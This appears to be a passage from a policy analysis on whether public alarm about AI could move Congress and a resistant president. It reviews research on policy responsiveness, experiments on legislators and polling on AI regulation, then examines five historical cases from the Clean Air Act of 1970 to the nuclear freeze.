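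The preferences of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups each predicted policy when modeled separately. When all three were included in one model, the coefficient for middle-income people fell from 0.64 to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while those for affluent people and interest groups were still 0.76 and 0.56. In that model, raising support among the affluent from one in five to four in five raised a proposal's chance of adoption from about 18% to 45%. The same increase among middle-income people made almost no difference. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy.

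Bashir objected that middle-income and affluent people agree too often for a regression to separate their effects reliably. The correlation between the two groups' views was 0.78, even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir simulated data with the same properties but gave middle-income people a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20% of trials, the estimated influence of middle-income people was still essentially zero.

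He also found that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions, and that middle-income people got their way on 47% of those. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien likewise concluded in 2017 that the rich win only slightly more often when the groups disagree.

Peter Enns raised another objection in 2015, arguing that affluent and middle-income people usually rank policies in the same order, even where the affluent support a policy less. If support for three proposals is 80%, 60% and 40% among middle-income people and 70%, 50% and 30% among the affluent, a government that listened only to the affluent would still start with the proposal middle-income people like most. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) argues that the link between unequal responsiveness and unequal outcomes is still not completely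 clear.

These replies seriously weaken the claim that average citizens have no influence. They weaken the finding about interest groups less, because those groups' positions had almost no correlation with the views of either income group, so the regression could separate their effect more easily. Much of business groups' advantage over mass-membership groups came from having about twice as many groups active on a typical issue, since one group of either kind had about as much influence as one of the other. New organisations of parents or workers could therefore influence AI policy, as Schattschneider would have expected.

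Still, the whole model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and a policy that matches a group's views does not prove that the group influenced it. If Congress restricts chip sales to China and 70% of the public approves, security hawks alone may have persuaded Congress. Before crediting the public, a researcher would want evidence that members changed their votes after hearing from constituents, which is easier to get from experiments on legislators.

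More recent data suggest that the party in power also matters. *Race, Responsiveness, and Representation in U.S. Lawmaking* (Markarian, Hacker and colleagues, 2025) compared federal lawmaking with the preferences of 520,000 Americans from 2006 to 2022. Every racial group got the outcome it wanted about half the time, according to Loyola University Chicago. But when Republicans held the presidency or the Senate, Black Americans lost 7 to 9 percentage points more often than white Americans. Under Democratic control, the gap largely disappeared or reversed. The study did not cover AI, but its results suggest that, under Trump, a change of mind among Republican voters would count for more than an equal change among Democrats.

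### The thermostatic model

Policy can change opinion too. In the thermostatic model, which Wlezien introduced in 1995 and Soroka and Wlezien, in *Degrees of Democracy*, developed further, people judge policy much as they judge the temperature of a room. They ask for more heat when it is colder than they like and stop asking as it warms up. In symbols:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the actual level, and R, the relative preference, is how much more or less policy people want. Polls on whether the government should do more or less about something measure R, not P*.

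On the 0-to-100 scale of regulation from the pivot model example, suppose the public prefers 60 and the actual level is 20, so R is 40. If the government deregulates to 10, R rises to 50, although nobody has changed their mind about the right level. If Congress later passes a law that raises the level to 50, R drops to 10. Polls would then show a sharp fall in demand for more regulation because the public had got most of what it wanted, though opponents might call the fall a backlash.

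The model therefore predicts that deregulation will increase public demand for regulation, provided that people notice it. *On Policy Responsiveness* (Wlezien, 2026) reports that opinion behaves this way on many issues but not all, and that most people know little about what government does. Few Americans probably noticed when Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements for AI developers. By the same logic, a voluntary scheme that people mistake for a strict one could reduce demand for a law, even if developers' behaviour barely changed.

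A thermostatic response is hard to distinguish from ordinary alarm about AI. If models become more capable and the public's preferred level of regulation rises from 60 to 70 while policy stays at 10, R, the demand for more regulation, also goes up. A rise in demand since January 2025 could therefore fit either explanation. Comparing states would be a better test. Under the thermostatic model, if Californians noticed their state's frontier AI law, their demand for further state rules should have fallen relative to demand in states that passed nothing.

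Wlezien also warns against reading too much into R. Large majorities of Americans want to spend less on "welfare" and more on "the poor". People also favor more government action when a question omits its cost. A poll on AI rules that mentions neither compliance costs nor competition with China may overstate how much regulation people would accept.

### When presidents lead and when they follow

Leaders may also change what the public wants, so a match between opinion and policy could mean that the public followed its leaders. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey's *What Moves Public Opinion?* (1987) compared the content of network television news with changes in opinion from one survey to the next. News commentators and experts had strong effects. Popular presidents tended to move opinion towards their position, but unpopular ones did not. Interest groups tended to move opinion away from the positions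 they supported.

If that still holds, an unpopular president would struggle to talk the public out of wanting AI rules, while scientists who warn about AI might persuade both voters and Congress. But Americans no longer get their news from a few networks, so these effects may be much larger or smaller now. There is also some evidence that politicians don't routinely prepare the public for what they plan to do. Wlezien notes that changes in opinion rarely anticipate later changes in policy in the way they would if politicians did this.

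In 2001 Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a model of when presidents pander, which means backing a popular policy they privately think is a mistake. In the model, the president knows more than voters about what a policy will do. If voters will see the results before the next election, he does best to choose the policy he expects to work. But if the election comes first and the race is close, he has a reason to follow the polls. A president who is almost certain to win or lose gains little by pandering and can use his own judgement.

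Canes-Wrone and Shotts later studied presidents' budget proposals and found that presidents followed public opinion more closely on issues people know from everyday life. Presidents' popularity and the timing of elections also mattered. A president might therefore respond sooner to worry about children's chatbots than to worry about stolen model weights, which few voters have to think about.

The Constitution bars Trump from being elected president again, so the main reason for pandering in the model does not apply to him. He may still care about his reputation or about Republican candidates in 2028, but those candidates would suffer most of the electoral damage from an unpopular position. Public pressure seems more likely to reach him through Republicans in Congress who have to face voters. A president who will not run again also needs less campaign money from the industry, which makes it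 easier for him to act against AI companies if his advisers or intelligence officials convince him to.

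## Experiments on lawmakers and voters

Public pressure can reach a president through members of Congress only if those members notice it and change their votes. A correlation between calls and votes is poor evidence that they do, because a legislator who gets many calls in favour of a bill probably represents a district that elected someone already inclined to support it. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators receive the calls. The two groups then differ only by chance before the calls begin, so if their votes later differ by more than chance can explain, the calls must be the cause.

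Legislatures are small, so experiments on them have trouble ruling out chance. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators who got calls vote for a bill, compared with 48 of 100 who got none. The calls seem to have raised support by 12 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 26 points. Researchers can narrow that range by comparing legislators with similar voting records, but it usually stays wide.

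### When lawmakers hear from voters

In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about spending proposals that the governor had put to a special session of the state legislature. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2014) pointed out that legislators may have shared the results with colleagues in the other half. If they did, the gap between the two groups probably understates the effect.

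So some legislators seem to vote against their constituents' wishes because they don't know what those wishes are. But the governor had proposed the spending, so a legislator could vote for it without defying the executive.

A few messages can also change votes. In an experiment published in 2009, Daniel Bergan arranged for a random set of New Hampshire legislators to receive emails supporting a smoking bill. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, about three emails per legislator raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points. Bergan and Rick Cole later ran a similar experiment with phone calls in Michigan. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that at least one call from a constituent made a legislator 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill, regardless of party or how competitive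 the district was.

Both effects were statistically significant, but the essay calls the evidence "not strong", and it is even weaker as evidence about Congress. New Hampshire's House has 400 members, who earn $100 a year and have little staff, so three emails stand out. A member of the US House represents about 760,000 people and would hardly notice three emails. State bills like these tend to face little organised opposition, whereas a federal AI bill would face lobbyists and perhaps a veto threat.

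Even if the Michigan effect applied in full to all 53 Republican senators of early 2025, it would add only about six votes to a bill's existing Republican support. A bill backed by every Democrat would need 13 Republican votes to end debate and 20 to override a veto.

### What politicians think voters want

Few legislators see a proper poll of their district, so most have to guess what their constituents think. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) compared politicians' guesses about their districts with estimates from a very large national survey. The guesses came from 3,765 surveys of state legislators and candidates, collected in 2012 and 2014.

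Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they really were. The largest error was on background checks for all gun sales. About 84% of people in the average district supported them, but politicians on average guessed 48%. Republicans underestimated support by 42 points and Democrats by 32, and politicians in closely contested districts were little more accurate.

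Politicians in districts with more support for a policy guessed higher, but their guesses were too low overall. Republican politicians typically didn't think even a bare majority of their district favoured same-sex marriage until actual support passed 70%.

Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians were hearing from an unrepresentative group of people. In 2008 Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to report having contacted their House member's office, and they were especially likely to contact Republican members. Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* offers a different explanation. It reports less evidence of a general conservative bias and more of a tendency among elites to assume that the public agrees with them.

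Neither group of researchers asked about AI, and their explanations lead to different expectations. If politicians misjudge voters because of who contacts them, a wave of calls from worried parents could correct the errors. If politicians mostly project their own views, a senator who dislikes AI rules will tend to assume that voters dislike them too, and a security hawk will tend to assume that voters also fear China.

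Members of Congress also depend on their staff. In August 2016 Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed 101 senior aides, mostly chiefs of staff and legislative directors. More than 80% rated constituents' opinions or messages as very or extremely important to the advice they gave. Yet 91% underestimated support for background checks, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Aides who expected a close election were hardly more accurate, and those who expected their boss to win by only two points still misjudged opinion on background checks by about 43 points.

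Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups made larger errors than those who relied more on unions and other mass-membership groups. That is only a correlation, so the researchers added an experiment. They asked aides to imagine getting letters about a bill, and varied at random who had written them:

| Who wrote the letters | Aides who thought them very or somewhat representative of constituents |
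|---|---|
| Employees of a large local company | 62% |
| Ordinary constituents | 34% |
| Members of a nonprofit citizens' group | 29% |

Only 17 to 36 aides saw each version, and fewer than one in ten of those invited took the survey. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the advantage of the employees' letters was too large to explain easily by chance.

Hertel-Fernandez and his colleagues also wanted to know whether donors change aides' minds, which few aides would admit. They gave aides a list of people and groups and asked only how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. For half the aides, the list also included a group that had contributed to their boss's campaign. The average count was 2.84 without that item and 3.30 with it, which implies that about 45% of aides had changed their view after talking to a donor group. Because the sample was small,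 the true share could be anywhere from near zero to nearly 100%.

The evidence that donors get meetings is firmer. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2015) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members, all of whom were donors. The organisation told a randomly chosen group of offices that the visitors had given money. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in offices that were not told.

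### How widespread worry can fail to reach a vote

In a hypothetical House district with 700,000 residents, 70% want compulsory safety tests for frontier AI. Most never contact their representative, but 150 write in to support the tests. A company building a data centre in the district fears that testing will slow its customers down, so it gets 400 employees to write against the tests.

Congressional offices generally log every call, email and letter by issue and position, and aides often use the tallies when recommending how to vote. In this case the tally would show 73% opposition. If the aides also regard the employees as more typical of the district, the representative may vote against the tests, sincerely believing that the district opposes them.

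A poll of the district or a flood of calls could correct that mistake. But low salience or party leaders' control of the floor could still stop the bill, and an experiment that improves a legislator's information can't measure how often that would happen.

### Getting legislators' attention on AI

The closest thing to a field experiment on AI policy took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Schiff and Schiff and an AI think tank emailed about 7,300 state legislators (*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some emails only introduced the organisation. Others added either expert information about AI or a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, or growing competition between the United States and China.

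The stories increased engagement by 30% over the plain introduction, and did about as well as expert information. Engagement meant clicking on the material, or registering for or attending a webinar. In both parties, emails about economics and geopolitics did no better than emails about ethics and social harm. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond.

This suggests that hawks and worried citizens can both get the attention of legislators, at least those who haven't made up their minds. But attention falls far short of a vote. A 30% increase could mean that 13 legislators in 100 clicked instead of 10, and legislators can read about a wrongful arrest without committing to regulate frontier models.

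### Making voters more worried

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether politicians could mobilise people over AI and automation. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people from the United States (3,979), Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned people to read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about jobs and the economy, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject. The table gives the changes from those levels in percentage points.

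| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement thus increased people's support for intervention but not their willingness to act. Willingness to sign a petition also overstated action, since only about 3% of the sample went on to sign one. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

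Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians have been slow to campaign on AI. They may be right, but their participants read one short statement once. A real campaign repeats its message for months and tries to tie it to the news, while opponents respond. The statements were also about jobs and not, for example, a model that helps someone make a pathogen. The main survey ended before Trump's second term, so it could not measure any reaction to the deregulatory stance.

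### The China argument

The argument that strict rules would give China the lead in AI has some effect on voters. America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling group, found that the prospect of China leading in AI can soften support for restrictions, although only a minority favored rapid development. Republicans may be more open to the argument, since 54% told Pew Research Center (2026) that being the leader in AI was important, compared with 34% of Democrats.

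Still, support for rules seems to hold when voters hear the arguments against them. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation in April 2026, even when the question included a warning that the United States might lose its lead. In June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presented policies alongside the strongest objections to them in a survey of 1,007 likely voters, who chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative.

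The institute is an advocacy group and wrote the objections itself, and the industry's advertisers might write more persuasive ones. Swartz's question mentioned China to every respondent, so it can't show how much the China argument reduces support. To measure that, a pollster would have to leave China out of the question for a random half of the sample and compare the answers.

The argument may also lead people to support policies other than deregulation. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would restrain China. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Conservatives were also more worried than liberals that China would get chips and use them against the United States, which is a reason for export controls. A senator could therefore respond to fear of China by backing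 a treaty or chip controls and still do nothing about American models.

### Candidates and party cues

Voters who want a rule may not reward a politician for proposing it. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, studied candidates who promise to protect workers from technological change. According to Battiston and colleagues, such promises win less support than promises to protect workers from offshoring. McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) similarly reports that Americans are more likely to turn to authoritarian leaders when companies move jobs abroad than when automation threatens jobs.

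One possible reason is that offshoring gives voters somebody to blame. If so, a candidate might win more support by attacking a particular AI company than by warning about automation in general. That would fit Culpepper, Lee and Shandler's results on the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

Trump voters may be more receptive than these results suggest. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* reports that these voters were more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies and hold them liable for harm, and would oppose Republicans who pushed to accelerate AI. But people who have just answered a series of questions about AI are thinking about it, and they may not be when they vote.

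For *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, the same institute showed almost 6,200 people quotations from prominent figures, in random order and without names. People agreed more with Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with the AI investor Marc Andreessen. Removing the names is a good way to test the arguments, but it also removes the party cue, which is knowing whether one's own party's leaders support or oppose something. Battiston and colleagues' use of a fictitious politician had the same drawback.

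Party cues could matter a great deal because opinion on AI has not fully split along party lines. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries with 2,012 American participants, found no link between ideology and support for regulation. *How new issues become polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators, found that compromise on AI was common at first, partly because neither party owned the issue. It identifies several things that can make such an issue partisan, including disputes over what the problem is and which policy tools to use.

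Researchers could test Trump's influence directly by describing the same safety-testing law to a large sample of Republicans and telling a random half that he opposes it. If support were 40% in that half and 70% in the other, a Republican senator would have good reason to distrust polls that don't mention him. If support were nearly the same in both halves, defying Trump on AI would look much safer.

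## Historical cases of public alarm against a reluctant president

Experimenters can randomly choose which legislators get phone calls, but they can't create a national scare or a resistant president, so evidence about those has to come from history. In five American political fights between 1970 and 2001, much of the public was alarmed about something and the president resisted at least part of what people wanted done. Congress got more than the president wanted in four of them, and historians still disagree about the fifth. These cases are weak evidence of how often public alarm overcomes a president's resistance, because they are remembered partly for how they ended, and many other alarms produced no law. They are more useful for working out what alarm contributed, since the winning side usually had other help too, such as a law about to expire or an industry with its own reasons to go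 along.

### Car emissions in 1970

In a May 1969 Opinion Research Corporation poll, 1% of Americans named pollution as one of the country's most important domestic problems. Two years later, 25% did. An oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, in early 1969 had set off much of this concern, and nearly one American in ten took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. Carmakers were also involved in a scandal. In September 1969 they settled a federal antitrust suit that accused them of conspiring for more than a decade to hold back pollution controls.

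President Richard Nixon did not oppose clean air laws as such, but Daniels, Follett and Davis, in *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, trace much of his interest in them to Senator Edmund Muskie, a Democrat who chaired the Senate's pollution subcommittee and looked likely to run against him in 1972. Nixon told an aide not to try to "out-clean" Muskie, because it was impossible. But in February 1970 he sent Congress a 37-point programme that included national air quality standards, and parts of it went further than anything Congress was then considering. In June the House passed a bill close to what he had asked for.

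Muskie, whom the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader had just attacked for going easy on polluters, responded with a much stricter bill. It would require cars built from 1975 to emit 90% less pollution than federal standards allowed for 1970 models, and allow carmakers an extension of at most one year. John Sherman Cooper, the senior Republican on the full committee, admitted that probably nobody knew whether the industry could meet that standard. The Senate passed the bill 73–0 on 22 September, according to the Congressional Record (1970).

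Nixon's aides disliked the deadline but were afraid to say so publicly. John Whitaker, who handled environmental policy, warned in September that opposing it in public would make the administration look "too soft on pollution". They tried to persuade the House negotiators instead. In a November letter, which appears in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing, the health secretary Elliot Richardson accepted 1975 as a target but asked for a way to grant further extensions. Another aide had hoped to delay any agreement until after the midterm elections, when the White House would have more freedom to act.

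He was partly right about the effect of elections. House negotiators accepted the 1975 deadline just before the midterms, then claimed after the election not to remember agreeing to it. If fear of voters had been the only pressure on them, the deadline should have been dropped then. But Muskie refused to bargain and told his side he would rather let the bill die, and the House negotiators gave way in December. Much of this account comes from Muskie's own staff director, Leon Billings, who had reason to make him look good, but the result is not in doubt. Nixon signed the bill on 31 December and did not invite Muskie to the signing.

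The existing air pollution law was about to expire, which helped Muskie because Congress needed a replacement. That explains why a bill passed in 1970, but not why it required a 90% cut, since the milder House bill would also have replaced the old law. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston, 2014) instead argues that older industrial states gained an advantage by imposing minimum standards on less developed ones. This explains limits on factories, which can move to a laxer state, better than it explains a limit on every new car in the country. The car industry also remained opposed, and dealers in Kentucky were wiring protests to Cooper shortly before the vote. The best explanation for the law's severity is public alarm, to which two politicians responded because both wanted to win the 1972 election.

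The subcommittee's staff expected officials to weaken the law later, so they changed "may" to "shall" in the draft, and the senators let citizens sue the government for failing to act. Thomas Jorling, the Republicans' lawyer on the committee, recalled their view that "discretion always meant either delay or non-performance". William Ruckelshaus, Nixon's nominee to run the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), promised senators that he would enforce the deadline whatever the administration thought of it.

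Even so, Congress postponed the requirements after the oil embargo of autumn 1973. *The 1970 Clean Air Act* (Muskie, 1973) describes a national campaign by the car industry to change them. The EPA's *Milestones* gives the original limit for hydrocarbons as 0.41 grams per mile by 1975. Carmakers eventually had to meet that limit, five years late, with the 1980 models. Congress also loosened the limit for nitrogen oxides.

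### The supersonic airliner

In the same months, Nixon was fighting to keep federal funding for an American supersonic transport, or SST. Britain and France were already building Concorde, and the Soviet Union had the Tu-144. In *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, Nixon called the willingness to "maintain technological leadership" a mark of America's greatness. Opponents objected to the noise, the rising cost, and possible damage to the ozone layer and the climate.

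In December 1970, the Senate voted against funding the plane. The House and Senate then compromised by funding it only until the end of March 1971, which forced another round of votes, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

| Date | Chamber | Against the SST | For the SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | Senate | 52 | 41 |
| 18 March 1971 | House | 217 | 204 |
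| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 51 | 46 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | 58 | 37 |

In March, the House voted to remove $134 million for prototypes, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971). Nixon then personally lobbied senators, telephoning Cooper and writing to Margaret Chase Smith, the other wavering Republican, while Vice President Spiro Agnew stood by to break a tie. Smith voted no. According to Time's *How the SST Died*, Nixon lost 17 Republicans, more than a third of his party's senators. The administration tried to revive the plane in May but suffered a heavier defeat, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971).

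Nixon's side had made the competitive argument forcefully. The White House warned that a defeat might cripple an ailing aerospace industry. Just after the March vote, a television network reported that Japanese companies had offered $1 billion for the whole project, though officials in Tokyo denied it. Nixon openly opposed the project's critics but still lost, and many members of his own party voted against him. This precedent counts against the expectation that the China argument will defeat every proposal on AI.

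But the SST's opponents had a much easier task than Muskie. A programme that depends on yearly funding ends if either chamber refuses the money, and the president can't restore it with a veto. So 51 of the 97 senators voting were enough, whereas overriding a veto would have taken 65. The March deadline also worked against Nixon, because the money would stop if Congress did nothing. The case is therefore good evidence that Congress can withhold something a president wants, but poor evidence that it can impose a duty he opposes.

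It is harder to say how much environmental alarm contributed to the result. A senator unconcerned about ozone could still have opposed the plane because of its cost, and the vote counts don't show which motive mattered more. The 1970 election doesn't seem to have changed the balance in the Senate. Seven of the 11 new senators opposed the plane, and Time found that their predecessors had split the same way.

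Rivals did build supersonic airliners, as Nixon's side had warned. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, but only the British and French national airlines bought it, and the two governments never recovered what they had spent. The United States lost little by dropping out. That offers limited reassurance about AI, where winning the race may be far more valuable.

### The right to know about chemicals

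In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Eight months later, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to the hospital. In most American states, people living near a chemical plant then had no right to know what it released into the air.

President Ronald Reagan's EPA responded to Bhopal with guidance to help communities plan for accidents. Supporters of compulsory disclosure wanted more, and they sought it through the renewal of Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, whose taxes had lapsed in September 1985. The House's bill already required companies to tell the public about roughly 400 extremely toxic chemicals. In December two Democrats, Bob Edgar and Gerry Sikorski, offered an amendment that also covered routine emissions posing long-term risks. The League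 of Conservation Voters' *Superfund* (1985), a scorecard from an environmental group that backed the amendment, records the vote as 212–211. The Los Angeles Times' *Superfund Financing* noted that the amendment greatly broadened the original rule.

The vote was so close that one member switching sides would have changed the result, and the alarm over Bhopal and Institute almost certainly swayed at least one. But compulsory disclosure still barely won a majority, a year after a disaster that killed thousands and four months after a leak in the United States. If the amendment had been a separate bill, Reagan could have vetoed it with little risk.

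Being part of the larger Superfund bill protected the disclosure rules. In April 1986, according to the conference outline *The 1985/1986 Amendments to the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act*, House and Senate negotiators were deadlocked, mainly over how to pay for the cleanups. Reagan's veto threats were also about taxes. That October the Senate approved the final bill 88–8 and the House 386–27, both far above the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Reagan signed it on 17 October, with the disclosure rules as Title III of the U.S. Congress' *Superfund Amendments and Reauthorization Act of 1986* (1986). The disclosure rules had earlier survived by one vote, and most of the final majority had formed over other issues.

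Large majorities did not always restrain Reagan. In the same weeks Congress passed a clean water bill without a single dissenting vote. It then adjourned, and Reagan killed the bill by leaving it unsigned, a move called a pocket veto that gives Congress no chance to override. He announced this on 6 November, two days after the midterm elections. Superfund had reached him before the elections, and the cleanup programme was running out of money. (Congress passed the water bill again early in 1987 and overrode his second veto.)

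Chemical companies had not wanted the broader reporting rule, so a change in industry's interest doesn't explain the result. But disclosure required less of them than the 1970 law had required of carmakers, because they could comply without inventing anything. The rule also lasted, although President George W. Bush's EPA relaxed it in 2006 before Congress restored it in 2009.

### Airport screeners in 2001

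Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines hired private contractors to check passengers and bags. On 11 October the Senate voted 100–0 to give the job to federal employees. Bush's administration praised the Senate for acting, but PBS NewsHour (2001) reported that Bush and his transportation secretary, Norman Mineta, thought federalising airport security would be difficult. Tom DeLay, a House Republican leader, promised to oppose it vehemently.

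The Senate also voted 96 to 1 for a bill that expanded surveillance powers. The same fear was therefore giving the president authority he had asked for, along with a workforce he had not requested. This fits Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's expectation that security emergencies strengthen the executive.

House leaders first tried to delay the bill. The Dubya Report, a website critical of Bush, claimed that polls overwhelmingly favoured federal screeners, but that a spokesman for the Speaker still promised the bill a "slow track". On 1 November, the House rejected the Senate's version 218–214, then passed its own bill 286–139. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack* explains that the House bill would have allowed contractors to keep doing the screening under federal supervision. Abrams (2001), in *House OKs aviation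 security bill*, called the day a major victory for the White House.

The victory ended fifteen days later, on 16 November, when the House voted 410–9 for a compromise that gave the Senate most of what it wanted. The compromise put about 28,000 screeners on the federal payroll for at least three years, after which airports could return to private companies, according to PBS NewsHour's *Congress Sends Aviation Security Bill to President* (2001). Bush signed the bill three days after the vote.

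Public fear was already intense on 1 November, so it can't by itself explain why so many members changed position in the next two weeks. House leaders had shown they could pass their own bill, but they still needed an agreement with the Senate, whose members had all voted for federal screeners, and they wanted it soon. *House Approves Airline Security Package* (2001), a press release from the office of David Dreier, the Republican chairman of the House Rules Committee, announced that Bush would sign before Thanksgiving, when huge numbers of Americans fly. Members who opposed the compromise would have had to explain to holiday travellers why there was no law. The crash of an airliner in New York on 12 November probably also made delay less attractive, although it turned out to be unrelated to terrorism.

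The industry's interest had changed as well. Contractors stood to lose the work, but the much larger airlines needed frightened passengers to come back. The Southeast Missourian's *Congress OKs sweeping air security bill* quoted Senator Ernest Hollings, who had sponsored the Senate's bill, calling the result "more than anything else an airline stimulus bill". In Yandle's terms, the airlines were bootleggers who had joined the Baptists. Bush had also expressed doubts rather than threatened a veto. This case shows how quickly Congress can act after a catastrophe, but of the four successes it is the weakest evidence that alarm can defeat a determined president or a united industry.

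### The nuclear freeze

Unlike the four earlier fights, the nuclear freeze required the president to negotiate with an enemy. In 1979 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. By 1982, with Reagan building up the American arsenal, her proposal had grown into a mass movement. Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that the movement had the support of most of the public and of mainstream religious, professional and labour organisations.

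Reagan was hostile to a nuclear freeze, which he thought would lock in a Soviet advantage. Before the House voted on a freeze resolution in August 1982, an alarmed White House called or wrote to nearly every wavering member, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November*. A milder substitute that Reagan backed won 204–202. In December Congress refused to release money to begin producing the MX, a new long-range missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credited the movement and called the refusal the first time a modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons programme.

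In May 1983 the House finally passed a freeze resolution, 278–149. Papers Past's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reports that the resolution was not binding, that the Senate was unlikely to pass it, and that Reagan's supporters had added a condition ending any freeze unless arms reductions followed within a set time. Even if it had been a binding bill, the House vote was seven short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Twenty days later Reagan thanked the House for backing the recommendations of his commission on strategic forces, which included deploying the MX missile (Reagan Library (1983)). This backing reversed a victory over the MX that the movement had won less than six months earlier.

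The freeze produced no law, and there is disagreement over whether it helped bring about the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. George Bush, who had been Reagan's vice president, denied in 1992 that it had, crediting "peace through strength", and some historians agree with him. But Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* reports that former Soviet leaders deny that American military power overawed them. Wittner also interviewed Reagan-era officials and concluded that they had listened to critics of the arms race. The Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*, a review of Henry Richard Maar's history of the movement, reaches a similar conclusion, although the reviewer had argued the same thing before.

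Peterson, in a study of the movement's politics, objects that Wittner gives the movement too much credit, because it failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term. This objection is serious because the treaty came in that term. According to an intermediate account published by Macmillan, the movement faltered after 1983 and won no concrete policy measures, but it pressed the administration to tone down its ambitions and encouraged a move towards negotiations.

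The order of events supports the middle view. Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration*, finds the first signs of public influence in early 1981, when West European leaders facing large protests at home pushed Reagan's divided administration to reopen talks on intermediate-range missiles. That November, Reagan proposed that both sides give up all such missiles, and some of his officials liked the offer because they expected the Soviets to refuse it. The American freeze campaign was still small, so the Europeans deserve most of the credit for that step.

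By the spring of 1982 the campaign was clearly influencing the White House's public actions. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* describes a special group that officials set up to counter the campaign. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* reported that Reagan called for arms reductions partly to defuse support for a freeze. The treaty came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and eventually accepted much the same bargain that Moscow had earlier rejected.

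Most plausibly, public alarm made Reagan offer more than he otherwise would have, and a new Soviet leader then accepted. This would count as an executive shift, though it took about six years and depended on a foreign government. It also suggests that an offer made partly to calm voters can have real effects later, because the president has publicly committed himself and someone may accept.

### What the successes share

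In all four successes, doing nothing would have had obvious consequences by a particular date. The air pollution law was expiring, the SST's money ran out in March, Superfund's taxes had already lapsed, and Thanksgiving was coming. The freeze had no such deadline, so if the resolution failed, the arms race would continue as before, and members who had voted for it could tell their constituents they had tried.

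Three of the successes were also disputes over part of a bill whose main purpose the president accepted. Nixon wanted a clean air law, Reagan wanted some form of Superfund, and Bush wanted safer airports, so a veto would have blocked something each president wanted. Nixon opposed the SST's critics outright and lost, but the critics needed only a majority in one chamber. None of the five is a case in which public alarm alone led Congress to impose a new duty on an industry that the president was determined to keep free of it.

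Republican votes also mattered. Republican presidents faced all five alarms, and in 1970 and 2001 every Republican senator who voted backed the stricter bill. Fewer Republicans defected over the SST, but the number was still striking. If 17 Republicans had broken with Trump and joined every Democrat in the Senate of early 2025, they could have ended debate on an AI bill but would have been three votes short of overriding a veto.

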